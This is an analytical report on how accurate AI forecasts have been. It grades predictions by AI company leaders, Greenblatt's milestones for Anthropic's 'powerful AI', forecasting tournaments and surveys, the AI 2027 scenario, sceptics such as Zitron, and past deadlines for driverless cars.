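Suleyman tried to avoid this kind of dispute. In June 2023, when he ran the AI company Inflection, he said it was "totally unclear" whether the Turing test was a meaningful milestone, since it doesn't show what a system can do. He proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million. The system would have to invent a product, plan an online business, find manufacturers and sell the product. Fortune reported that he expected AI to pass this test within two years, by June 2025.

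No AI system is publicly known to have done this by then, or since. The closest example in this record is Claude Fable 5.2's attempt in November 2026 to launch a newsletter for sales representatives, which still had to find customers. A model from mid-2025 is very unlikely to have done better. The verdict is therefore "not met", with a ratio of at least 1.7. Suleyman gets no Brier score, because the two-year deadline is in the reporter's words. Boys Who Cried AI's *Mustafa Suleyman* quotes a longer deadline from his book *The Coming Wave*, "in the next five years". Under that deadline, the claim is open until 2028.

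Even this test leaves room for luck. Suppose that an AI-run business has a 2 percent chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million, and a developer starts 100 of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

The developer would probably pass the test while spending $10 million and getting back about $2 million from the expected two successes. To rule this out, a judge would have to fix the number of attempts in advance. The judge would also need to decide whether the million is sales or profit.

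### Why the vaguer claims tend to pass

Nobody claims that Suleyman's test has been passed. The predictions people call correct are those about conversation and advice, partly because so little evidence is needed to confirm them. "Programs will read legal documents" is vague enough to come true as soon as some program reads some documents usefully. Musk's "anything digital" is also vague, but the vagueness doesn't help him, since a single task at which people remain better is enough to refute it.

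The other reason is that a grader can choose how to interpret a prediction after seeing the outcome. A model could count as "like" an educated person if it can hold a pleasant conversation for an hour, handle an hour of questioning by an expert, or do a year of satisfactory work. Models passed the easiest of these tests first. A sympathetic grader can accept that as enough, while a hostile one can always require a harder test, as the archive did with Altman's prediction about lawyers and doctors.

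The same thing could happen to Musk's most recent claim. Mehta points out that if "beating" a field means becoming an essential tool in it, AI has already started to do so. Altman gave a more extreme example in February 2025, when he told an audience that he did not expect to be smarter than GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 six months later, but no one ever proposed a test that could show whether he was smarter than the model.

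A success on one of these claims is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than a success on a claim with a fixed threshold, such as Amodei's 90 percent on SWE-bench, but it is still some evidence. In March 2021 ChatGPT did not exist, and many people would have doubted that millions would be asking a program about their symptoms within two or three years. Altman was right about the direction, though he did not say how good the advice would be.

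### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House recommendations on AI policy and wrote in a blog post about them, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed that September that the company still held roughly the same view. Greenblatt, who examined the forecast for Redwood Research in late 2025, knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI.

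The company listed four abilities, and AI had not fully reached any of them by December 2026. One was to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which AI is still far from doing. It has come closest in mathematics, where its results are easiest to check. In machine learning, expert reviewers rejected both of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues had agents write.

Powerful AI would also be able to use every interface available to a person doing digital work. Amodei told Patel that the best score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from perhaps 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in about 15 months, but he still named computer use as one of the obstacles to deployment. Later in 2026, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed five out of every six projects.

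The other two abilities in Anthropic's prediction were working through complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks, and interacting with the physical world. Models have worked alone for hours on software tasks, and OpenAI says its agents complete some tasks that would take a researcher a few days, though often with help. The physical ability is harder to judge. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where the idea of powerful AI comes from, mentions ordering materials and directing experiments. An agent that can fill in an order form can already order materials, but running a laboratory's experiments for a month would be a much better test.

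The essay adds that a company could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Greenblatt turned the description into three kinds of work that such a system should be able to take over almost completely:

- AI research and development, at least as fast as people would advance it
- the remote part of scientific research at any given company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
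- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He would call the forecast clearly false if AI systems plainly could do none of these things by the start of July 2027. That is a generous deadline for "early 2027", and it has not passed, so the forecast is still open.

### Milestones on the way to March 2027

Anthropic published no intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen in 2026 for powerful AI to finish training in March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that a group of forecasters published in 2025, in which AI reaches the same level in September 2027. He judged that the real world was about four months behind the scenario by October 2025. To meet the March 2027 date, AI would therefore have to make the same progress in 17 months that it makes in about 27 months in the scenario.

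| Date | Milestone | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI usually completes an engineer's one-day task; engineers work 1.8 times as fast | Task length met at about the right time; speed cannot be settled |
| June 2026 | AI usually completes a two-week task; engineers work almost 3 times as fast | Task length very probably missed; speed cannot be settled |
| September 2026 | AI usually completes tasks of many months; engineers work about 5 times as fast | Task length not met on OpenAI's evidence; speed cannot be settled |
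| December 2026 | AI automates research engineering fully or almost fully | Open until the end of the month, but very unlikely |
| February 2027 | AI automates all of AI research and development | Open |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Open |

The task lengths refer to randomly chosen engineering work inside an AI company. Greenblatt guessed that a model's time horizon on such work would be half its horizon on METR's tests, which are tidier. By that guess, Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tests in February 2026, could handle engineering tasks of about six hours. Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April, could handle tasks of at least eight hours, a full working day. By this estimate, AI reached the March milestone almost on schedule.

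Two working weeks are 80 hours, or 160 hours on METR's tests, which is ten times the length at which those tests stop being reliable. To stay on schedule, the horizon would have had to double every 27 days between March and June, rising from 16 hours to 160. Greenblatt expected it to double about every 170 days, and at that pace it would reach two working weeks in autumn 2027. Mythos Preview's actual horizon could be longer than METR's lower bound, but it is unlikely to be ten times as long.

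OpenAI's figures from September 2026 support the same conclusion, since people still often had to help its agents with tasks of a working day or less. OpenAI had therefore not automated a junior research engineer's job, which was the milestone for that month, let alone nearly all of research engineering. Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI, but its reported 45-fold rise in code per engineer measures volume and can't show that its engineers work five times as fast.

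The best public clue about speed is Amodei's own guess, in February 2026, that coding models made Anthropic's work "15-20%" faster in total, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. He prefaced the figure with "maybe, I don't know", and nobody outside the company can check it. It may not be far below the March milestone, which covers only engineering. By Amdahl's law, engineers who work 1.8 times as fast would speed up the whole company by about 17 percent if engineering took up a third of the time.

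Anthropic never adopted these milestones, so missing them doesn't refute its forecast. A sudden breakthrough could still make up the lost time. Greenblatt thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend come about once a decade in AI, which is one reason he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only 6 percent. He also expected the last gaps in the models' skills to take longer to close than the trend suggests, because automating a company's engineering means matching its best engineers on their hardest problems. Even after engineering is automated, he thought another one to four years might pass before AI could do everything on Anthropic's list.

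He took one opposing argument more seriously. In the 18 months before he wrote, AI had gone from barely being able to do any software engineering by itself to being fairly good at many kinds. Someone who extrapolates from that experience, and distrusts measures such as the time horizon, could reasonably expect AI to fully automate engineering after another 18 months.

Events in 2026 have partly supported that view. Greenblatt's trend put the time horizon at 16 hours by the end of the year, and Mythos Preview reached at least that about eight months early. Progress has been faster than he expected but slower than Anthropic's date required. He had said in advance that in that case he would shorten his own timeline and Anthropic should probably lengthen its own.

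### How firmly Anthropic holds its date

Anthropic's wording of the forecast varied. The blog post said "we expect", but the recommendations said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei's 2024 essay was even more tentative, saying that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The "could" versions would not be proved wrong if powerful AI had not appeared by July 2027. The recommendations also said without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which will prove false if it has not been built by the time the administration ends in January 2029.

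Greenblatt settled on 50 percent as a fair reading of the chance Anthropic gave to powerful AI arriving by early 2027. On the logarithmic score, Anthropic would then lose 1 bit either way. Greenblatt, who gave 6 percent, would lose only 0.1 bits if powerful AI does not arrive in time and 4.1 bits if it does. He would finish 0.9 bits ahead of Anthropic or 3.1 bits behind, so even a failed forecast would be modest evidence about which of them predicts better. Reading "we expect" as 75 percent would double Anthropic's loss to 2 bits if the forecast fails.

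In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the country of geniuses clearly did not exist yet, because "we would know it" if it did. He was 90 percent sure that it would come within ten years, and he had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three. The end of that range, February 2029, is 20 months later than the date Anthropic had given 11 months earlier, read generously as the end of June 2027. That is a slip rate of 1.8.

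But in the same month as Anthropic's blog post, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he was 70 or 80 percent confident of much the same thing within two to four years. That range ended in March 2029, so his own deadline has not moved, although he sounded less sure of it in 2026. The company's official date was earlier than his. Not all leaders have pushed their dates back. According to a post that Marcus reproduces, Altman said in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not thought superintelligence was coming soon, but now thought it might be.

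Patel asked why, if Amodei believed his dates, Anthropic was not buying as much computing power as it could. Amodei answered that he was much less certain about revenue than about the technology. A company has to order data centres a year or two ahead, and if it planned for tenfold annual sales growth that came a year late, it would go bankrupt. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the technology by one or two years, or possibly five. This answer is sensible, but it means Anthropic's spending can't be used to check how confident he is.

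They disagreed mainly about whether AI needs to learn on the job. Patel said that he still hires people for tasks that models do at "seven-out-of-ten" quality, because a person improves over six months as they learn his tastes and his audience. Amodei replied that a model can read in a moment what an employee takes months to absorb, as already happens with a company's code. He added that researchers may also solve learning on the job within a year or two. Patel pointed out that code is unusual because it is written down. He asked when he would be equally happy with an AI or a human video editor after six months of working together, and Amodei again guessed one to three years. Patel will be able to judge that prediction by February 2029, based on whom he chooses to employ.

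## Published scorecards and the record of outside forecasters

Several people have compiled tallies of AI predictions, and the totals look very bad for the forecasters. The longest, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), lists 44 claims by 30 researchers, founders and commentators, all of which failed. Musk made six of them, and Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg made two each. To judge whether company leaders forecast worse than other people, we also need to know how the compilers chose the claims and how well people who don't run AI companies did on similar questions.

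### Tallies of well-known claims

Keenable's list contains 44 claims, all of them failures, because Keenable looked only for failures. To be included, a claim had to come from a well-known person, be checkable, have a deadline before 28 August 2026 and have a published assessment that it had missed. The list therefore shows that people have made this kind of mistake since 1950, but not how often they make it. Keenable says that the list is not a census and that several entries are debatable, including one by Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, who gave probabilities rather than one date.

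Only two of the 44 errors were too pessimistic, partly because the list includes only forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Cautious people tend to say that something is decades away or will never happen. If someone predicted in 2022 that no AI would win a mathematics medal before 2035, and one did in 2025, the list would still omit that error because 2035 has not come yet.

By 4 September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts, with one hit and four misses. The hit was a forecast that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on that outcome against another researcher, Paul Christiano. Three of the misses were company leaders' claims: Amodei's about code, Altman's about agents and Musk's about AI smarter than any human.

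The fourth miss dates from 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The Ledger judged this by the number of radiologists in the United States, which grew by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. That growth settles whether his advice was good, but not whether software could read scans better than a radiologist by 2021, as he had predicted.

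The Ledger sets out to record the "loudest" predictions, so its claims are not a random sample. Even if they were, one hit in five would mean little, since that result fits a true success rate of anything from about 1 to 72 percent.

Jessica Taylor, who evaluates AI predictions each year, judged 12 claims about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions*. By a count of her verdicts, nine overestimated AI, one underestimated it, one was partly right and one was correct. The underestimate was her own, about a word puzzle. She calls her collection a convenience sample and says it is biased mainly because people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will soon be impressive.

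A scorecard built from press reports can understate a leader's accuracy even if every claim is graded correctly and none is picked because it failed. Suppose a chief executive makes 100 checkable claims in a year. Eighty are modest, such as a prediction that the next model will cost less to run, and 64 of those come true. The other 20 are bold, and four come true, so the overall hit rate is 68 percent. Newspapers mostly quote the bold claims, so the scorecard includes 15 bold claims and five modest ones. At the same success rates, three of the bold claims and four of the modest ones come true, and the scorecard reports 7 out of 20, or 35 percent.

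If compilers also remember failures better than successes, the result gets worse. The correction is easiest to write in odds:

true odds of a hit = odds in the list × (chance that a miss gets listed ÷ chance that a hit gets listed)

The Ledger lists one hit for every four misses. If a miss were four times as likely as a hit to be included, hits and misses would actually be equally common. Nobody knows the real factor, and the same uncertainty affects any review of leaders' claims that starts from what reporters chose to quote.

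### Forecasts chosen in advance

The usual remedy is to write the forecasts down before anyone knows the outcomes and then grade all of them. The State of AI Report has done this since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses so far. The report can't leave out its failures, though it grades its own forecasts. It argues that its hit rate shouldn't be compared with a coin toss, because most of its forecasts are about unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing. That is fair, but it publishes no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether 33 hits out of 69 is impressive.

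If partly correct forecasts get half credit, their forecasts about companies and products scored 75 percent up to the 2024 edition, compared with 63 percent for research and 38 percent for investment. There were only four investment forecasts, so the low score could easily be bad luck. The misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. If 2022 counts as the date, the slip ratio is about 4, worse than for most of the leaders' claims. The writers have also been too cautious. They count their prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as their worst recent miss.

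### The 2022 tournament

Better evidence comes from asking many people the same questions and recording their probabilities. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 people between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and the others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute gave them incentives to be accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

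Four of those questions were about what AI would be able to do. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many school and university subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
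| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected far too little, and the superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting skill, did worse than the experts. On the logarithmic score, the superforecasters' penalty for the Olympiad result was 5.4 bits and the experts' was 3.5. The penalty for Amodei's failed claim about code was 1.5 bits on Greenblatt's reading, and would have been 4.3 if Amodei had been 95 percent sure. By this measure, the superforecasters' error on this one question was larger than the error in the industry's best-known failed prediction, even on the most confident reading of that prediction. However, the superforecasters were predicting three years ahead, and Amodei only six months.

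The same forecasters who were too cautious elsewhere in the questionnaire were too optimistic about clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

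Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute points out that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or figures that move slowly, which favors such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about risks later in the century, so a good record of predicting next year's test scores gives little reason to trust someone's view of the distant future.

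### A standing panel of experts

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of the warnings from AI company leaders about imminent superintelligence. Both sets of predictions can therefore be compared directly with what happens to see which is closer.

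Early results suggest that the panel underestimated progress on test scores. In a round held in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33 percent, about five years earlier than forecast. A reader of that article pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI models. That makes the jump less dramatic, but the earlier models' combined total was already 20 percent of the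 set, above the 14 percent forecast for 2026.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80 percent of the time, on METR's measure, by the end of the year. The best result then was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the other two.

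The experts' figure implies a particular rate of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings, and 255 days remained in the year:

implied doubling time = 255 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 216 days

Greenblatt's forecast assumed 170 days, and METR's recent measurements were faster still. The typical expert had in effect predicted that progress would slow down.

The panel was also cautious about mathematics. Its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. If Alpöge's proof with Claude counts, this happened in November 2026. That would not make the 60 percent forecast a failure, but experts who spread that chance over 15 years did not expect it to happen in the second year.

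None of this settles the larger disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the panel's median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute's definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Anthropic's date for powerful AI was early 2027. However, the panel has been moving towards the leaders' view. The institute asked it twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with electricity at level 8. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

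Researchers' forecasts had moved in the same direction before, at least for specific tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compares 296 machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 with a group surveyed in 2016. The 2016 group gave an even chance that AI would write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and the 2019 group gave the same chance by 2034. The date had moved 25 years earlier in a little over three years, a slip rate of about −7.5. Musk's date for superhuman AI has instead moved later, with a slip rate of 0.83. The two groups' dates for human-level AI hardly differed, at 2058 and 2060. Such dates also depend on how the question is asked. Researchers asked for the year in which they would be 50 percent sure gave much shorter timelines than those asked for a probability by a fixed year.

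### The survey on 2025

The most useful comparison with the leaders is a survey on the state of AI at the end of 2025, which the forecasting organisation Sage ran through its website AI Digest. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people made predictions between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. In the same period, Amodei made his SWE-bench prediction, and Altman and Zuckerberg made theirs about agents and engineers.

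The table uses the medians and outcomes in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column is the actual rise divided by the rise the median respondent predicted, so a figure above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
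| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

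Amodei's prediction of 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified was nearly the same as the crowd's, and both were too high by similar amounts. A commercial motive isn't needed to explain his overestimate. Respondents reasoned that companies train hard for this test and that scores on most tests rise quickly once they start to climb, and he could have given the same reasons.

The crowd already believed in rapid progress, though. Sage recruited mainly through social media and its own newsletter. Nearly three quarters of the respondents said they had worked on or studied AI, most of those for five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later.

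Luck and timing helped with some of the scores. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best result on FrontierMath from 2 to 24 percent. That already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, so the near-perfect forecast of 40 percent depended heavily on those who answered later. On Cybench, the organisers had told respondents that the best score was 35 percent, unaware that an American government institute had measured 45. Some respondents also wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

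The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The three companies' combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) reached nearly twice the median forecast. This was partly the fault of the question, which showed respondents a total of $4.7 billion based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8 times.

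Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, made the same mistake and predicted about $17 billion. Applied to the corrected figure, her growth rate would have given about $24 billion, still a fifth too low. She also overestimated scores on almost every benchmark. She notes that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

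Sage also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, which, like launch dates, the company itself decides. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance of a "high" rating for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and Epoch AI counts that rating as having happened. Binksmith and colleagues had said in May 2025 that they would not be able to settle the question, because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system.

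### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027*, the scenario Greenblatt used to work out milestones for Anthropic, contains many dated numerical predictions. Its makers, AI Futures Project, graded the ones for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), comparing how fast each quantity moved with how fast the scenario had predicted. They put the overall figure at about 0.65, where 1 means exactly on pace and 0.5 means half as fast.

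A steady pace converts directly into lateness:

slip ratio = 1 ÷ pace = 1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5

The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 was 21 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of this period to December 2027. The same calculation moves the end of the period from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly from now on, so it estimates mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead.

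The individual predictions behind the single figure varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that models would reach 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. It predicted that an AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication, but OpenAI did not reach that valuation until October. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The length of software tasks that AI can complete grew either on pace or a third too slowly, depending on whether one uses the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error, or the underlying model.

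The 0.65 also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which mostly kept to schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The forecasters preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate. This lowered their score, which is reassuring because they were grading their own work. They also say that their timelines got longer during 2025. By the time of the grading, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

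Much of the scenario's description of 2025 was right. It predicted that agents for personal tasks would struggle to find many users, and that coding agents would begin to change programmers' work but would often be unreliable. It underestimated competition, giving the leading company a lead of three to nine months when the real gap seems to have been two months at most.

### Sceptics and their errors

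Sceptics' errors are harder to collect than enthusiasts', because sceptical claims often have no date. A claim that language models will never do a certain thing can be settled only if they do it. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist and the most prominent sceptic among senior people at the large companies, appears in the AI Forecast Ledger only once, for his still-pending prediction that human-level AI is about a decade away.

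Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who is one of the industry's most widely cited critics, made checkable claims. Luu reviewed them in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* and found them generally wrong. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that neither Google nor Microsoft knew how to grow any more. In 2025 revenue rose by 22 percent at Meta, 15 percent at Google's parent company and 17 percent at Microsoft, and all three grew faster in the first half of 2026. Zitron also thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. He saw no realistic buyer for Cursor, which makes a programming tool, but the company sold for $60 billion.

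Luu's review has a selection problem of its own. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions that favoured neither right nor wrong ones, then read the original posts and removed untestable claims. He is openly scornful of Zitron and says his own article almost certainly contains mistakes. But he left out a claim that other critics had wrongly counted as a failure. They said Zitron had predicted OpenAI's collapse, but Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. Luu considered that prediction almost certain to come true.

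The most damaging evidence against Zitron is OpenAI's sales growth. According to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, OpenAI announced at the end of March 2026 that it was earning $2 billion a month, up from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024, a sixfold rise in 15 months. Zitron distrusts company-reported figures like this one, but it fits the other estimates of OpenAI's revenue.

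Critics of the industry have been more accurate about whether AI could do whole jobs reliably than about whether people would use it and pay for it. Gary Marcus made the one fully correct claim in Taylor's evaluation, predicting that no single system would solve more than four of his ten sample tasks by the end of 2025. Zitron's claims were about use and payment.

### Test scores, revenue and work

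The direction of the errors depends more on the subject of the question than on who answered it.

| Forecaster | Test scores | Revenue and growth | Effects on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Much too low | Not asked | None settled |
| Expert panel | Too low | None settled | Open |
| Survey on 2025 | About right overall | Much too low | Not asked |
| Cotra | Mostly too high | Too low | Not asked |
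| *AI 2027* | Too high on SWE-bench | Slightly too low | Too high for research speed |
| Company leaders | Too high on SWE-bench | None graded | Mostly too high |
| Zitron | No number given | Much too low | No number given |

The bias in forecasts of test scores has varied. Forecasts were far too low in 2022, before most people had used a language model. By the end of 2024, those from people who followed the field closely were roughly right. The expert panel draws on a wider range of professions, and its forecasts were still too low in 2026. Accuracy seems to depend more on how closely forecasters follow the trend than on whether they sell AI.

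Everyone in the table who forecast revenue was too low. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Cotra was one of the 421 respondents and all the forecasts depend on the same few companies in the same year. The risk of bankruptcy, which Amodei described to Patel, also gives leaders a reason to be careful with revenue forecasts that they don't have with test scores.

AI earned more than people expected while doing less of their work than they expected. Revenue measures what customers think the help is worth, so a large total can come from small gains spread over many people. About 127 million people paying $20 a month would spend $30.4 billion in a year, and they might use the product only for drafts and questions without giving up a single task completely. Businesses will also pay for a tool that helps an employee a little.

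Measurements of how much AI speeds up programming disagree. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, whose median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project thinks even this means much less than a doubling for research as a whole, since researchers still have to wait for computing power. It now thinks it overestimated the speedup at the start of the scenario, so its current estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for the start.

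Most outside forecasts about work have not yet come due. The expert panel predicted what share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies would have a year or less of experience. That share was 15 percent in both 2019 and 2023, then fell to 7 percent, and the median expert expects it to stay near that level through 2040. The first of the panel's forecasts comes due in December 2026. Cotra's next revenue forecast is for the same month, when she expects OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $110 billion a year.

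## Comparison with self-driving and fusion deadlines

Like AI company leaders, the executives who promised driverless cars were predicting a technology that their own engineers were building, and unlike most outside forecasters, they had something to sell. In October 2016 Elon Musk, as head of Tesla, set the goal of a drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch, including the charger" (Brown 2021, *Hands at 10 and 2*). Nobody made that trip in a Tesla without intervening until January 2026.

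Fusion power is the other usual comparison, because people joke that it is always a few decades away. The figures below exclude it because a fair test would require each fusion company's original promise and the present state of its machine, and we have confirmed neither. We therefore don't know whether AI company leaders are more punctual than fusion companies.

### Ten dates for driverless cars

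*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), lists 20 dates that major executives had announced by 2017. Eighteen of the dates had passed, and none of those 18 predictions had come true, even late. In an earlier edition, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) reported that 17 of 23 dates had passed. The two editions give different totals, but neither records a success.

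The eighteen failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost all of them depended on the same technology, which came late. The count also depends on Brooks's strict standard. He doesn't consider a car self-driving if a person in a control room sometimes tells it what to do, and even today's robotaxis don't meet that standard.

He took his list from Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a web page that gives a source for each claim. Five of the ten claims below come from that page. All five date from 2016, the year with the most entries, and each comes from a different company and predicts a checkable event within five years. Musk made three of the other claims. The remaining two came from John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Where a speaker named only a year, the deadline is the last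 day of that year.

| Claim | Made | Deadline | Outcome on a strict reading | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj Nair, Ford: cars that need no driver reach the market | 27 February 2016 | End of 2020 | Not met by 1 January 2026 | At least 5.0 years |
| Johann Jungwirth, Volkswagen: first self-driving cars on the market | 23 April 2016 | End of 2019 | Not met by 1 January 2026 | At least 6.0 years |
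| Richard Holman, General Motors: self-driving cars on the road | 10 May 2016 | End of 2020 | Not met by 1 January 2026 | At least 5.0 years |
| Delphi and Mobileye: a self-driving system for many makes of car | 23 August 2016 | End of 2019 | Not met by 1 January 2026 | At least 6.0 years |
| nuTonomy: commercial self-driving taxis in Singapore | 29 August 2016 | End of 2018 | Not met by 1 January 2026 | At least 7.0 years |
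| Zimmer, Lyft: most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 18 September 2016 | 18 September 2021 | Not met | At least 5.2 years |
| Musk, Tesla: Los Angeles to New York without a touch | 19 October 2016 | End of 2017 | Not met | At least 8.9 years |
| Musk, Tesla: a million robotaxis | 22 April 2019 | End of 2020 | Not met | At least 5.9 years |
| Musk, Tesla: unsupervised driving in Austin | 29 January 2025 | 30 June 2025 | Met late, in January 2026 | 7 months |
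| Waymo: service in Austin and Atlanta | By 1 January 2025 | End of 2025 | Met on time | None |

Holman was describing what most people in the industry expected, not a General Motors plan. The minimum delay runs only to the day of Brooks's last check for the first five rows, and to 4 December 2026 for the others.

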